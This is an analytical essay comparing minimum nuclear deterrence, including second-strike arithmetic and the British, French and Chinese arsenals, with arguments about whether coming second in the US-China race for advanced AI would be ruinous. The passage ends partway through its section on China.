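# Coming second: minimum nuclear deterrence compared with the race for advanced AI

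## What it means to be second in a nuclear or an AI competition

Under minimum nuclear deterrence, a state deters attack by keeping a nuclear force just large enough to retaliate with damage that no attacker would accept. It does not try to match its rival's arsenal. Britain, France and China have for decades kept forces much smaller than those of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). Even if China, which has about 620 warheads today, passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

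Second place in artificial intelligence (AI) has a much worse reputation than second place in nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads, so his view implies that a rival's lead in AI could make a nuclear superpower helpless. By contrast, far smaller nuclear powers have remained safe despite a rival's lead in warheads. The two technologies may differ this much, or people may have misjudged one of them.

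### Basic terms

Minimum nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear first strike and still retaliate. Erästö (2022), in *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'*, treats this as the least that a deterrent force must be able to do. In theory two weapons would be enough, provided the enemy knew that at least one would survive. In practice analysts want more, and proposals for a minimal American arsenal typically range from a few hundred warheads to about 1,000. A few extra weapons guard against losses, but Erästö argues that survival depends mainly on how a state builds and hides its weapons (in submarines, on mobile launchers, deep underground) and less on how many it has.

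Sufficiency is the point beyond which more weapons add little to a state's security, whatever its rival has. Parity is rough equality with a rival in the number or capability of weapons, and it was a central concern of American and Russian arms control for decades. Erästö considers parity largely irrelevant for deterrence. Even an attacker with the larger force can be deterred by doubt that its first strike would destroy every opposing weapon, which is called first-strike uncertainty. Numbers do matter to a state that plans on counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's weapons and their command systems rather than its cities, because it wants more weapons each time its rival adds targets.

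Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It lies beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human-level cognitive abilities (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A state might have either one without the other. For example, a state that builds a superintelligence might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, because its rival might build one a few months later or still be able to threaten nuclear retaliation.

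### Three ways in which security can depend on relative strength

Suppose a state has strength *x*, its stronger rival has strength *y*, and the weaker state keeps a share *S* of full security, from 0 to 1. Real security does not come in such units, but the letters make it easier to see what each pattern depends on.

In the proportional pattern, *S* = *x*/*y*, so falling slightly further behind lowers *S* slightly. Two bakeries on one street compete roughly this way. The one with nine ovens sells somewhat less bread than its neighbour with ten, but stays in business. A strategic example is a long artillery duel between entrenched armies. The side with nine shells for every ten of the enemy's takes somewhat heavier losses than it inflicts, and its disadvantage grows gradually as its supply shrinks, at least until its line breaks.

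In the threshold pattern, *S* = 1 if *x* reaches some level *T*, and *S* = 0 if it does not. The rival's strength, *y*, does not appear in the formula. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?* that for anyone but a racing driver, the difference between a car that reaches 100 miles an hour and one that reaches 500 is irrelevant. A secure second-strike force follows the same pattern, because once enough warheads would survive to destroy what an attacker values, the attacker gains very little from its extra warheads.

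A contest is winner-take-all if the loser keeps almost nothing of value, however narrow the defeat, so that *S* is close to 0 whenever *x* is less than *y*. Internet search came close to this, and Furman cites Google, along with Meta in social networking, as the older model of a "winner-take-most" business. Nuclear weapons can also create a contest close to winner-take-all. If two hostile states keep all their missiles in the open, within reach of each other's first strike, whichever fires slightly sooner disarms the other. Erästö describes the resulting pressure to "use them or lose them". The same warheads produce a threshold when they are hidden in submarines, so the pattern depends on how states deploy a technology as well as on the technology itself.

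The table below applies the three formulas to a leader with a strength of 100 and a threshold of 10. The numbers are invented, and each entry is the share of security that the follower keeps.

| Follower's strength | Proportional | Threshold | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99% | 100% | about 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | about 0 |
| 15 | 15% | 100% | about 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | about 0 |

The value of second place is what the loser of a contest keeps, which can range from nothing to as much as the winner has. A follower at 15 has lost most of its security under the proportional pattern but none under the threshold pattern. A follower at 5 would be more secure under the proportional pattern, because a follower below the threshold has no security.

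In both the threshold and the winner-take-all patterns, a small shortfall can make a large difference to the outcome. A threshold is set by what the state itself needs, so the state can reach it and stop. In a winner-take-all contest, the state has to beat its rival, so the level it must reach rises each time the rival improves. The nuclear threshold can also move. The number of weapons a state needs depends on how many would survive an attack and get through, and a rival with better sensors, more accurate missiles or working missile defences can push that number up. Erästö thinks recent military technology has done this, and offers the growth of China's arsenal as an illustration.

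### Two separate claims

The idea that coming second is safe in nuclear weapons but ruinous in AI combines two claims, that nuclear weapons follow the threshold pattern and that advanced AI follows the winner-take-all pattern. Either could be false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The two states with the most nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union, kept trying to match each other long after both could retaliate with ruinous effect, which is awkward for the nuclear claim. Erästö attributes the race mainly to extensive counterforce targeting and the goal of winning a nuclear war, and argues that such far-reaching plans lack credibility as long as retaliatory forces can survive. If so, the superpowers overlooked the threshold, and their arsenals are no evidence that it did not exist. But an inferior state could also lose things short of its survival, such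 as bargaining power in a crisis, and then the nuclear case would be partly proportional.

A second difficulty is that China, long the prime example of nuclear restraint, is now expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, according to SIPRI. The build-up could mean that Chinese leaders have concluded that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons increased the force needed for deterrence, or that they doubted all along that the old force was enough.

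Doubts about the AI claim mostly concern the idea of a finish line. Furman does not believe that there is one, and infers that nobody can win. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* similarly argues that AI is a continuous technology in which no single threshold confers a decisive advantage. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, asks what could happen in the six months or so between one country reaching AGI and another doing so that would put the first in a categorically different situation. Past leads give some support to this scepticism. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended after four years, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) judges that victories in the nuclear arms race and the space race did not last long or mean much.

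People who expect a decisive strategic advantage can answer Froman that AI systems able to do AI research might turn a lead of months into one the follower never closes. If that happened, the short life of earlier leads would be a poor guide to later ones. Furman's argument is also partly compatible with their view, because he expects the very best models to keep mattering for cybersecurity and certain cutting-edge research, even when everyone else can manage with much worse ones. Cybersecurity is a small part of the economy, but a hostile state could do a great deal of damage there, so his car example is better evidence about markets than about security.

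The phrase "winner-take-all" covers two different losses. A company that loses the search market loses its business, but a country whose companies lose the market for AI models may become poorer and more dependent while keeping its territory, its army and, in some cases, its nuclear weapons. For a nuclear-armed loser to keep almost nothing, the winner's AI would also have to defeat retaliation, perhaps by finding the hidden weapons or disabling the systems that command them. For such a state, the winner-take-all claim about AI therefore implies that a second-strike force that is sufficient today would stop being sufficient. Bessent's remark about the defence budget implies the same. A loser without nuclear weapons has less protection, so the claim could be true for it even if it is false for a nuclear-armed neighbour.

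All three patterns also rest on the assumption that the winner controls what it has won. Furman regards rogue AI systems as a problem the United States and China would share, and if such systems emerged, the leader might lose along with the follower.

### Where the nuclear analogy strains

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about governing AI, and collected the usual objections to doing so. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Private companies dominate its development, while governments took control of nuclear work early. AI is also intangible, fast-moving and hard to verify, and governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition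 as a whole, mainly because AI is not a specific weapon, though many see the makings of an arms race in its military applications.

Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that several of its uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear strategy provides worked-out concepts, the failures of nuclear diplomacy serve as warnings, and the radical plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy make it easier to discuss bold proposals for AI. The argument is persuasive for concepts, since a term such as second-strike capability helps an analyst state precisely what a state behind in AI might lack. But the analogy does not justify predictions. The success of small arsenals, for example, is no evidence that a small AI programme would protect anyone. The nuclear age is also a single case, a limitation that Hatz notes in earlier work by Zaidi and Dafoe. The review included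 only works that set out to draw nuclear lessons for AI, so it was likely to miss scholars who think the exercise pointless, although Hatz cites several of them separately.

People can count warheads, and this difference from AI most complicates the question of what it means to be second. Declarations under the New START treaty used to give outsiders official figures for American and Russian strategic deployments (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The treaty expired in February 2026, but estimates still agree closely. Kristensen and Korda put the Russian stockpile at perhaps 4,400 warheads, within 5 per cent of the figure that the head of US Strategic Command gave Congress in March. A government that has decided how many warheads are enough can check whether it has that many.

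AI has no unit that corresponds to a warhead. A country can be second in the quality of its best models, in computing power, in adoption across its economy or in military use, and the rankings differ. The contents of JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* list seven dimensions of the competition, with hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as an expanding Chinese one. A Brookings podcast puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents, and China ahead in physical AI, which includes robots. China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to figures in The Cipher Brief, while American models stayed ahead by months. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a view among analysts that American companies see AI's value in AGI while China sees it in near-term applications, in which case each could finish first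 by its own measure.

Company ownership also makes it harder to say which country is ahead. A national lead in AI belongs first to companies that sell access to their models, and a rival can gain some of that lead through ordinary use of them. The Straits Times reported that US agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units of data that models process, from American systems over millions of requests. A government with more warheads than its rival does not have this problem, and it commands its warheads directly. A government whose companies lead in AI has to buy, borrow or requisition their systems before it can use them to coerce anyone.

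These kinds of second place may follow different patterns. The gains from adoption look roughly proportional to use, so a country whose offices and factories use AI somewhat less will gain somewhat less from it. Many routine military uses, such as translation or supply scheduling, look more like Furman's car, in that a good enough system does the job even if the rival has a better one. The winner-take-all claim is about the most capable models, particularly superintelligence and what an army or an intelligence service could do with it. China's lead in robots and the American lead in chips matter to that claim only to the extent that they help one country build such a model sooner or help the other withstand it.

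## How a small nuclear force deters a larger one

A nuclear arsenal deters through the damage it could still do after an enemy has attacked it. That damage depends on how many warheads the state owns, but also on where it keeps its weapons, how well they work and how good the enemy is at finding and stopping them.

### From warheads owned to warheads delivered

At any moment some warheads are in storage, under repair or in places the enemy can easily hit. The enemy may also find some of the hidden ones, some missiles will fail, and defences may stop others. The number that a state can expect to deliver is a product:

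expected arrivals = warheads owned × share ready and hidden × chance of surviving a first strike × reliability × chance of penetrating defences

Suppose a state owns 200 warheads, keeps a quarter of them on one submarine at sea, and assumes it will lose all the others. The table shows what happens to the warheads at each step, first if the submarine has a 95 per cent chance of staying hidden and then if it has a 50 per cent chance. All the numbers are invented.

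| Step | Warheads left (95% hidden) | Warheads left (50% hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 200 | 200 |
| At sea (25%) | 50 | 50 |
| Submarine stays hidden | 47.5 | 25 |
| Missile and warhead work (80%) | 38 | 20 |
| Warhead penetrates defences (90%) | 34 | 18 |

These averages do not describe what would happen in any single attack. The last column shows an average of 18 warheads arriving, but about 36 arrive if the submarine survives. Half the time, the enemy sinks it and escapes retaliation altogether.

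Suppose the state spreads the same 50 warheads over two submarines, and that finding one does not help the enemy find the other. The averages stay at 34 and 18, but the chance of losing everything falls. It drops from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 if each submarine has a 95 per cent chance of staying hidden, and from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 if each has a 50 per cent chance. If the second submarine instead carries 50 more warheads, the averages also double, to 68 and 36. The lower chance of total loss probably matters more for deterrence than the higher average, because an attacker hopes to avoid retaliation completely.

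This improvement depends on the submarines' chances of detection being independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has secretly learned to track every submarine of that type, building more of them cannot reduce the chance of total loss below 5 per cent. Using several types of weapon helps. *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub, 2010) proposes a much smaller American arsenal, but one still divided among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, partly because the mixture makes an adversary's task harder.

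Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, made a similar calculation in his 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He planned to have 3,440 weapons on alert by 1965. He estimated that after a well-planned Soviet attack, 2,482 of them would reach their targets under optimistic assumptions, 1,107 under middling ones and 399 in the worst case. The worst case is about 12 per cent of the alert force, a much lower share than the submarine in the example delivers.

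### When the rival's numbers matter

If the rival triples its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 3,000, 34 of the submarine's warheads are still expected to reach their targets, because the rival still does not know where the submarine is. The extra warheads matter only if they help the rival find or destroy the smaller force or intercept its warheads.

Extra warheads can help against targets that stay in one place. Suppose the weaker state has 100 missiles in separate silos, and each attacking warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. One warhead per silo leaves 30 missiles, two leave 9, and three leave about 3. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, simulated a strike with 1,289 American warheads on Russia's nuclear forces and found that it would severely damage more than 90 per cent of the missile silos. It would also wreck any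 missile submarines in port, but those at sea would escape.

McNamara put a price on this difference in a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which compared Minuteman missiles, kept in silos, with Polaris missiles, carried by submarines. For every thousand pounds of payload that would work and survive a light Soviet attack, Minuteman cost $6.9 million over ten years. Under a heavy attack the figure rose to $62 million, because so many of the missiles would be lost. Polaris cost $31.8 million in both cases, so it was the cheaper choice only against an enemy that could mount a heavy attack.

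How well missiles are protected and dispersed can matter more than how many there are. McNamara told Kennedy that the United States could have three times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union and still lack an adequate deterrent if its missiles were unprotected and close together. He still thought numbers mattered, because a large enough Soviet numerical advantage could overwhelm even hardened and dispersed silos.

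The other reason a small force need not grow with its rival is that it can aim only at cities and ignore new missile silos. Leitenberg (2026) points out that cities cannot move, so the list of targets for retaliation stays more or less constant. McNamara's target lists included 200 urban and industrial aim points in the Soviet Union for both 1965 and 1967, while his estimate of hardened missile sites rose from 200–500 to 400–1,100.

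### What each further warhead adds

In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara defined his minimum requirement, assured destruction, as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. To apply this, he had to decide how much damage was unacceptable. In 1962 he had suggested the loss of a quarter of the Soviet population, about 55 million people at the time, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry.

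His department then estimated what various numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities. The table gives the estimates for a population with little fallout protection, as the Natural Resources Defense Council reproduces them. The last column is the additional deaths in each row divided by the additional warheads.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
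|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 23,000 |

Each additional warhead does less damage because the first ones fall on the largest cities. McNamara said that beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would be attacking places with fewer than 20,000 people. Industry is more concentrated than population, so the added damage to industry falls off faster. Going from 400 warheads to 800 raises the share of industry destroyed by only three percentage points.

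The same effect meant that the American deterrent did not depend heavily on how many weapons reached their targets. In the 1961 estimates, when the number of delivered weapons fell from 2,482 to 399, the expected destruction of floor space in large Soviet cities fell only from 88 to 69 per cent. The Air Force and Navy wanted a larger force that would cost about $10 billion more over five years. In the worst case, it would have delivered 691 weapons instead of 399 but destroyed the same 69 per cent. Cities were among McNamara's highest-priority targets, so even a depleted force would have covered them. The additional weapons would have helped against military targets such as bomber bases, where expected destruction rose from 58 to 80 per cent.

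Despite diminishing returns, increasing the number of warheads from 400 to 1,600 would kill another 50 million people. The case for stopping at 400 is that a government willing to lose 68 million people would probably not be deterred by the prospect of losing 118 million. No calculation can prove this. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period quotes two of McNamara's former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who called the standard a "judgment" that the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted. By then the standard had fallen to 20–25 per cent of the population and half of industry. By the estimates in their book, which differ somewhat from those in the table, 200 delivered warheads would have met it.

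The submarine in the worked example falls far short of McNamara's standard. Suppose each of its warheads has a yield of 100 kilotons. According to Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), one such warhead could destroy about 50 square kilometres, an area that typically holds about 100,000 people in a large city. Thirty-four warheads could therefore devastate areas with about 3.4 million inhabitants, if those areas did not overlap. That would be a catastrophe for any country, but it is about one-sixteenth of McNamara's 55 million. Whether such a force deters depends on whether McNamara's standard is higher than deterrence requires.

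### Why uncertain retaliation can still deter

A purely calculating attacker would compare what it hopes to gain with the loss it risks, multiplied by the chance of suffering that loss. If losing several cities is 100 times as bad as the prize is good, the attack is not worth making whenever the chance of retaliation exceeds 1 per cent. If the submarine with only a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden belongs to a government with only a 20 per cent chance of ordering retaliation, the attacker still faces a 10 per cent chance of losing those cities, ten times the most it should accept.

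A leader who expects a catastrophe anyway, for example because an enemy attack seems imminent, may see attacking as the less dangerous choice. McNamara wanted assured destruction to deter even in such a crisis, which is one reason he set the requirement so high.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought that political leaders were far more easily deterred than strategists assumed. In 1969, in a passage that Forsyth and colleagues quote, he wrote that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". In the 1980s he gave the name "existential deterrence" to the caution that comes from the weapons' existence, whatever the official doctrine or targeting plan. Nobody can know what would happen after the first nuclear explosion, and he thought this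 uncertainty deterred leaders better than any carefully designed threat. But Bundy was describing two superpowers with very large arsenals that could survive an attack, so existential deterrence does not mean that possessing any nuclear weapon is enough.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that leaders often gamble on conventional war because the consequences of failure seem limited and far off. If the victim has nuclear weapons, the possible harm is immediate and obvious even to a poorly informed leader. Waltz thought that deterrence depends on the victim's ability to retaliate, because the attacker cannot be sure whether it will. Once a state has a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, he saw little point in comparing its size with the rival's. He even argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make war less likely.

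The political scientist Robert Jervis started from the fact that both superpowers were vulnerable. In earlier wars, a country could protect itself by defeating the enemy's army. When both sides can retaliate, a country can win every battle and still lose its cities, so military superiority no longer provides protection. Jervis also emphasised that governments cannot fully control a war once it begins, so even a small clash carries some risk of total destruction. That risk makes both sides cautious, but a determined government can exploit it, and the outcome of a crisis may then depend on which side cares more about the issue.

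Waltz, Jervis and Bundy all thought that large arsenals were unnecessary for deterring an all-out attack, but they had different expectations about lesser conflicts. Waltz expected nuclear-armed states to be careful even in minor conflicts, because these can grow. Jervis saw a greater possibility of threats and limited wars, and he accepted that superiority might matter if leaders believed it did. Bundy mainly argued that detailed plans for fighting a nuclear war added little to the caution that already existed.

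The fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, fits Jervis's version at least as well as Waltz's. The war stayed small, which Forsyth and colleagues attribute partly to nuclear caution, though they also describe it as a close call. But nuclear weapons had not made the two governments careful enough to avoid fighting.

### Four ways the mechanism can fail

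An enemy may be able to find a small force and destroy it before it can be used. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this objection in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He was answering a journalist, Richard Rovere, who had imagined the United States with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers against a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Ten bombs deter only if the enemy expects some of them to arrive, and Wohlstetter thought that these probably would not. His objection is decisive against old bombers on known airfields but much weaker against submarines at sea. An editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine that introduced his article therefore went too far when it used the same reasoning to attack minimum deterrence in general. In 1965, the Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* expressed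 confidence that the Soviet Union could not destroy any American missile submarines at sea, though better sensors could end that confidence.

Missile defences are a particular problem for small forces. The formula assumes that a certain percentage of warheads gets through, but a fixed stock of interceptors can stop only a certain number, however many warheads are fired. If 30 interceptors each stop one warhead, the submarine's 38 working warheads become 8, while a salvo of 1,000 becomes 970. In the 1965 memorandum, McNamara considered near-perfect protection against the Soviet Union virtually impossible, because Soviet planners could add weapons for less than the United States would spend on stopping them. But he thought a defence costing $5–8 billion could probably prevent substantial damage from the small force China might have in the 1970s. A state with a small arsenal can respond with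 decoys or more warheads.

The surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Cimbala and Korb (2024) include survivable command and communications among the requirements of even a minimum deterrent. The formula therefore needs another factor, the chance that a launch order gets through, which applies to every weapon at once. If two independently hidden submarines each have a 95 per cent chance of surviving, an attacker has 1 chance in 400 of escaping retaliation. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that no order reaches either submarine, the attacker's chance rises to about 1 in 10. A third submarine would barely reduce it, so the state would do better to spend the money on communications.

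Finally, the attacker may not believe the threat. Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, describes the paradox that a government threatens to do something it admits would be madness, so its enemy must conclude that it is either mad or bluffing. McNamara's answer was that the enemy must believe American will to be "unwavering". Bundy and Waltz thought less certainty was enough, because an attacker that is 90 per cent sure of a bluff still has to worry about the other 10 per cent. Their answer is more convincing for a nuclear attack on the state's own cities than for an invasion of an ally. After an invasion of an ally, the state still has its cities to lose, so the enemy has more reason to expect restraint.

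### The dispute over how much is enough

Official American estimates of how many warheads deterrence requires have ranged from a few hundred to several thousand. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?* collects several of them. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, believed that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of Defense, argued in 1990 that 1,000 warheads would be a very stable deterrent. After the Cold War, Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, co-wrote a report that recommended about 5,000.

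These estimates differ partly because some count only the warheads that must reach their targets, while others count the whole arsenal. Burke's 232 was the number needed to destroy the targets. To ensure enough survived, he wanted 45 submarines with 16 single-warhead missiles each, or 720 warheads, about three for every one he expected to need. McNamara's 400 were also delivered warheads, while Brown's 1,000 were the whole arsenal.

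Assumptions about survival matter more as the arsenal gets smaller. Forsyth and colleagues propose 311 weapons and reckon a surprise attack would destroy at most half, leaving more than 150. Losses could be higher. If only 12 per cent reached their targets, as in McNamara's pessimistic estimate for a very different force, 36 would arrive, which Bundy would have considered ample but McNamara would not. Cimbala and Korb calculate that under a limit of 500 deployed warheads, the United States could retaliate with more than 300 and Russia with more than 200. Their figures assume that both countries have already put their forces on higher alert, so a surprise attack in peacetime would leave fewer.

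People disagree most over whether nuclear weapons should do more than deter nuclear attack. McNamara rejected minimum deterrence in 1961 because it would leave the United States unable to limit the damage by attacking Soviet forces if deterrence failed, and because a force that could only destroy cities would do less to protect allies. Forsyth and colleagues reply that the United States should be wary of extending nuclear guarantees, since alliances can draw a country into larger wars. That is a reason to want fewer commitments, but it does not show that a small arsenal could meet the existing ones.

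Domestic politics also inflated the American arsenal. Michael Krepon's *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes Bundy's recollection that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number "acceptably large", not because he could show that strategy required it. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. The size of the arsenal is therefore weak evidence of how many weapons deterrence needs.

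## How Britain, France and China managed with smaller arsenals

American officials disagreed about whether deterrence needed a few hundred warheads or several thousand. Britain, France and China each settled for a few hundred and stayed near that level for decades. The table compares their stockpiles with those of the two superpowers, at their Cold War peaks and in January 2026. The 2026 figures are from Kristensen and Korda and exclude retired warheads. The peaks are approximate and are from historical estimates by Kristensen, Robert Norris and colleagues. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

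| State | First test | Cold War peak | Stockpile, 2026 | Deployed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 31,000 (1967) | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 1949 | 40,000 (1986) | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| Britain | 1952 | 500 (late 1970s) | 225 | 120 |
| France | 1960 | 540 (about 1991) | 290 | 280 |
| China | 1964 | 240 (mid-1980s) | 620 | 34 |

The Soviet arsenal at its peak was about 80 times as large as Britain's. Russia's is now about 20 times as large, because Moscow scrapped most of its warheads while Britain scrapped about half. Nobody attacked Britain with nuclear weapons at either ratio. That fits the threshold pattern, but the American promise to defend Britain could explain the absence of an attack just as well.

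### Britain and the Moscow criterion

Britain wanted to be able to deter the Soviet Union even if the United States stayed out of a war. A group of military planners calculated that it would take several hundred weapons to cause the breakdown of the whole Soviet Union. The Ministry of Defence never tried to deploy that many, according to *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a paper by the anti-nuclear campaign group Scottish CND. In 1962, the government's Joint Intelligence Committee set two lower standards, destroying 5 cities or destroying 20, with Moscow included in both.

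The argument for the lower standard was that Britain only had to leave the Soviet Union weaker relative to the United States. If Soviet leaders lost Moscow and four other cities in defeating Britain, they would then face an undamaged United States. Britain could therefore set a lower standard for its own force partly because the United States had a much larger one.

The ability to destroy Moscow without American help became known as the Moscow criterion. According to SIPRI, it was the basis of Britain's national target list, which was separate from the NATO list of more than 18,500 targets. Moscow was the centre of Soviet government, but it was also the hardest target in the country because it was the only city the Soviet Union had surrounded with missile defences.

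From the late 1960s, Britain relied on four submarines, each with 16 American Polaris missiles. Each missile carried three British warheads, for a total of 48 per submarine. *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (2025), from the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, says that by the early 1970s official analysis indicated that none of these warheads would get through as the defences around Moscow improved. The Royal Navy wanted to buy the newer Poseidon missile, which would have given each submarine 208 warheads. Ministers chose instead to modify Polaris, in a secret project called Chevaline.

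Chevaline reduced the number of warheads per missile from three to two, hardened both against nearby nuclear explosions and surrounded them with decoys. If each missile released 28 decoys along with its two warheads, a submarine's salvo of 16 missiles would look like 480 identical objects. If the defenders had 100 interceptors that never missed but had to pick their targets at random, they would stop six or seven of the 32 warheads, and about 25 would reach Moscow. Against the older Polaris, which had no decoys, the same interceptors could stop all 48 warheads.

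The number of decoys in this example is invented, but the number of interceptors comes from a 1974 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to 100 each. The agreement helped keep Britain's small arsenal sufficient, because without it the Soviet Union could have built more interceptors in response to Chevaline, and Britain would have had to spend more to keep up.

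Chevaline continued under four governments before ministers revealed it in 1980, when it had cost about £1 billion. It entered service in 1982. In 1975–76, while it was still in development, the Chiefs of Staff recommended aiming Polaris at targets other than Moscow. Stoddart's *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'* examines that recommendation. The Duff-Mason report of 1978, an official study of what should replace Polaris, also considered options that spared Moscow, such as severe damage to ten other cities. If one of those would have deterred the Soviet Union, Chevaline was unnecessary. Like McNamara, British officials had to judge how much damage was enough, and they preferred an expensive standard.

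Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. This takes four submarines, because those not on patrol are under repair, in training or travelling to or from port. The schedule has become harder to keep. Kristensen and Korda report that patrols have lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, which may have contributed to accidents and operating errors. In *(Dis)Continuous Deterrence* (2018), Fenwick questions whether continuous patrols are essential. An occasional gap would be dangerous only if an enemy noticed it and was ready to attack. But a government that sent its submarines back to sea during a crisis might appear to be preparing for war.

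Britain's nuclear force also depends on the United States, even though it is supposed to insure against American absence. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads, but draws its current missiles, Trident II, from a pool shared with the United States. A prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but Britain could not maintain the missiles indefinitely without American help. Kristensen and Korda note that the unpredictability of the second Trump administration raised significant concerns about this partnership in 2025.

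### France and deterrence of the strong by the weak

Charles de Gaulle, who became president of France in 1959, did not trust the American guarantee. According to Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, he argued that nuclear parity between the superpowers had made the guarantee less credible. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a president in Washington who defended Paris would be putting New York at risk. France tested a bomb in 1960, put nuclear bombers on alert in 1964, and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966.

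The French called their strategy "deterrence of the strong by the weak". Its best-known theorist, the air force general Pierre Gallois, argued that the damage a country must threaten is proportional to its value as a prize. Suppose that conquering France is worth 20 to Soviet leaders and conquering all of western Europe is worth 100, and that they see a 50 per cent chance of retaliation. France can deter an attack on itself by threatening a loss worse than 40. To protect the whole region at the same odds, it would have to threaten a loss worse than 200. The argument is weaker if France was the last obstacle to controlling western Europe, because Soviet leaders would then have had more reason to take the risk.

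French officials commonly said that deterrence required the ability to destroy at least as much as France itself represented in people and industry. France had about 50 million inhabitants in the late 1960s, so this standard, taken literally, was nearly as demanding as McNamara's 55 million deaths. By the American estimates, meeting it would have taken roughly 200 one-megaton warheads. France then had a few dozen Mirage bombers, each with a bomb of less than a tenth of a megaton. Any deterrent effect this early force had depended on Soviet leaders being unwilling to lose even a few cities, as Bundy assumed they were.

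Sufficiency remains official French policy. According to *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a public brochure from the Ministry for the Armed Forces, France rejects parity and sizes its arsenal by the threats it may face and the defences its missiles must penetrate. France also rejects nuclear war-fighting on the battlefield. Its president may order a one-time nuclear warning to show that a conflict has changed in nature and give the enemy a last chance to stop. This option partly addresses the problem that a threat of massive retaliation for a limited attack may not be credible, although an enemy could still dismiss the warning as a bluff.

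An independent nuclear arsenal requires a large industry. France makes its own warheads, missiles and submarines, and has kept at least one armed submarine at sea since 1972. It has dismantled its plants for making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, so new warheads must use recycled material. It must still produce tritium, a gas used in the warheads, because half of any stock decays every 12 years. But France was less independent than de Gaulle's language suggested. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that the United States had secretly helped the French nuclear programme since the 1970s.

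### How China lived with a vulnerable force

China had no nuclear-armed protector after its break with the Soviet Union around 1960. When it tested its first bomb in October 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It did not deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States, the DF-5, until 1981, and two decades later it still had only about 20. The missiles stood in fixed silos with their warheads stored separately, and crews had to load them with liquid fuel before launch.

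In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear strategy, simulated a Soviet first strike on China's nuclear forces in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. He argues that China relied on its opponents' uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy all its nuclear weapons.

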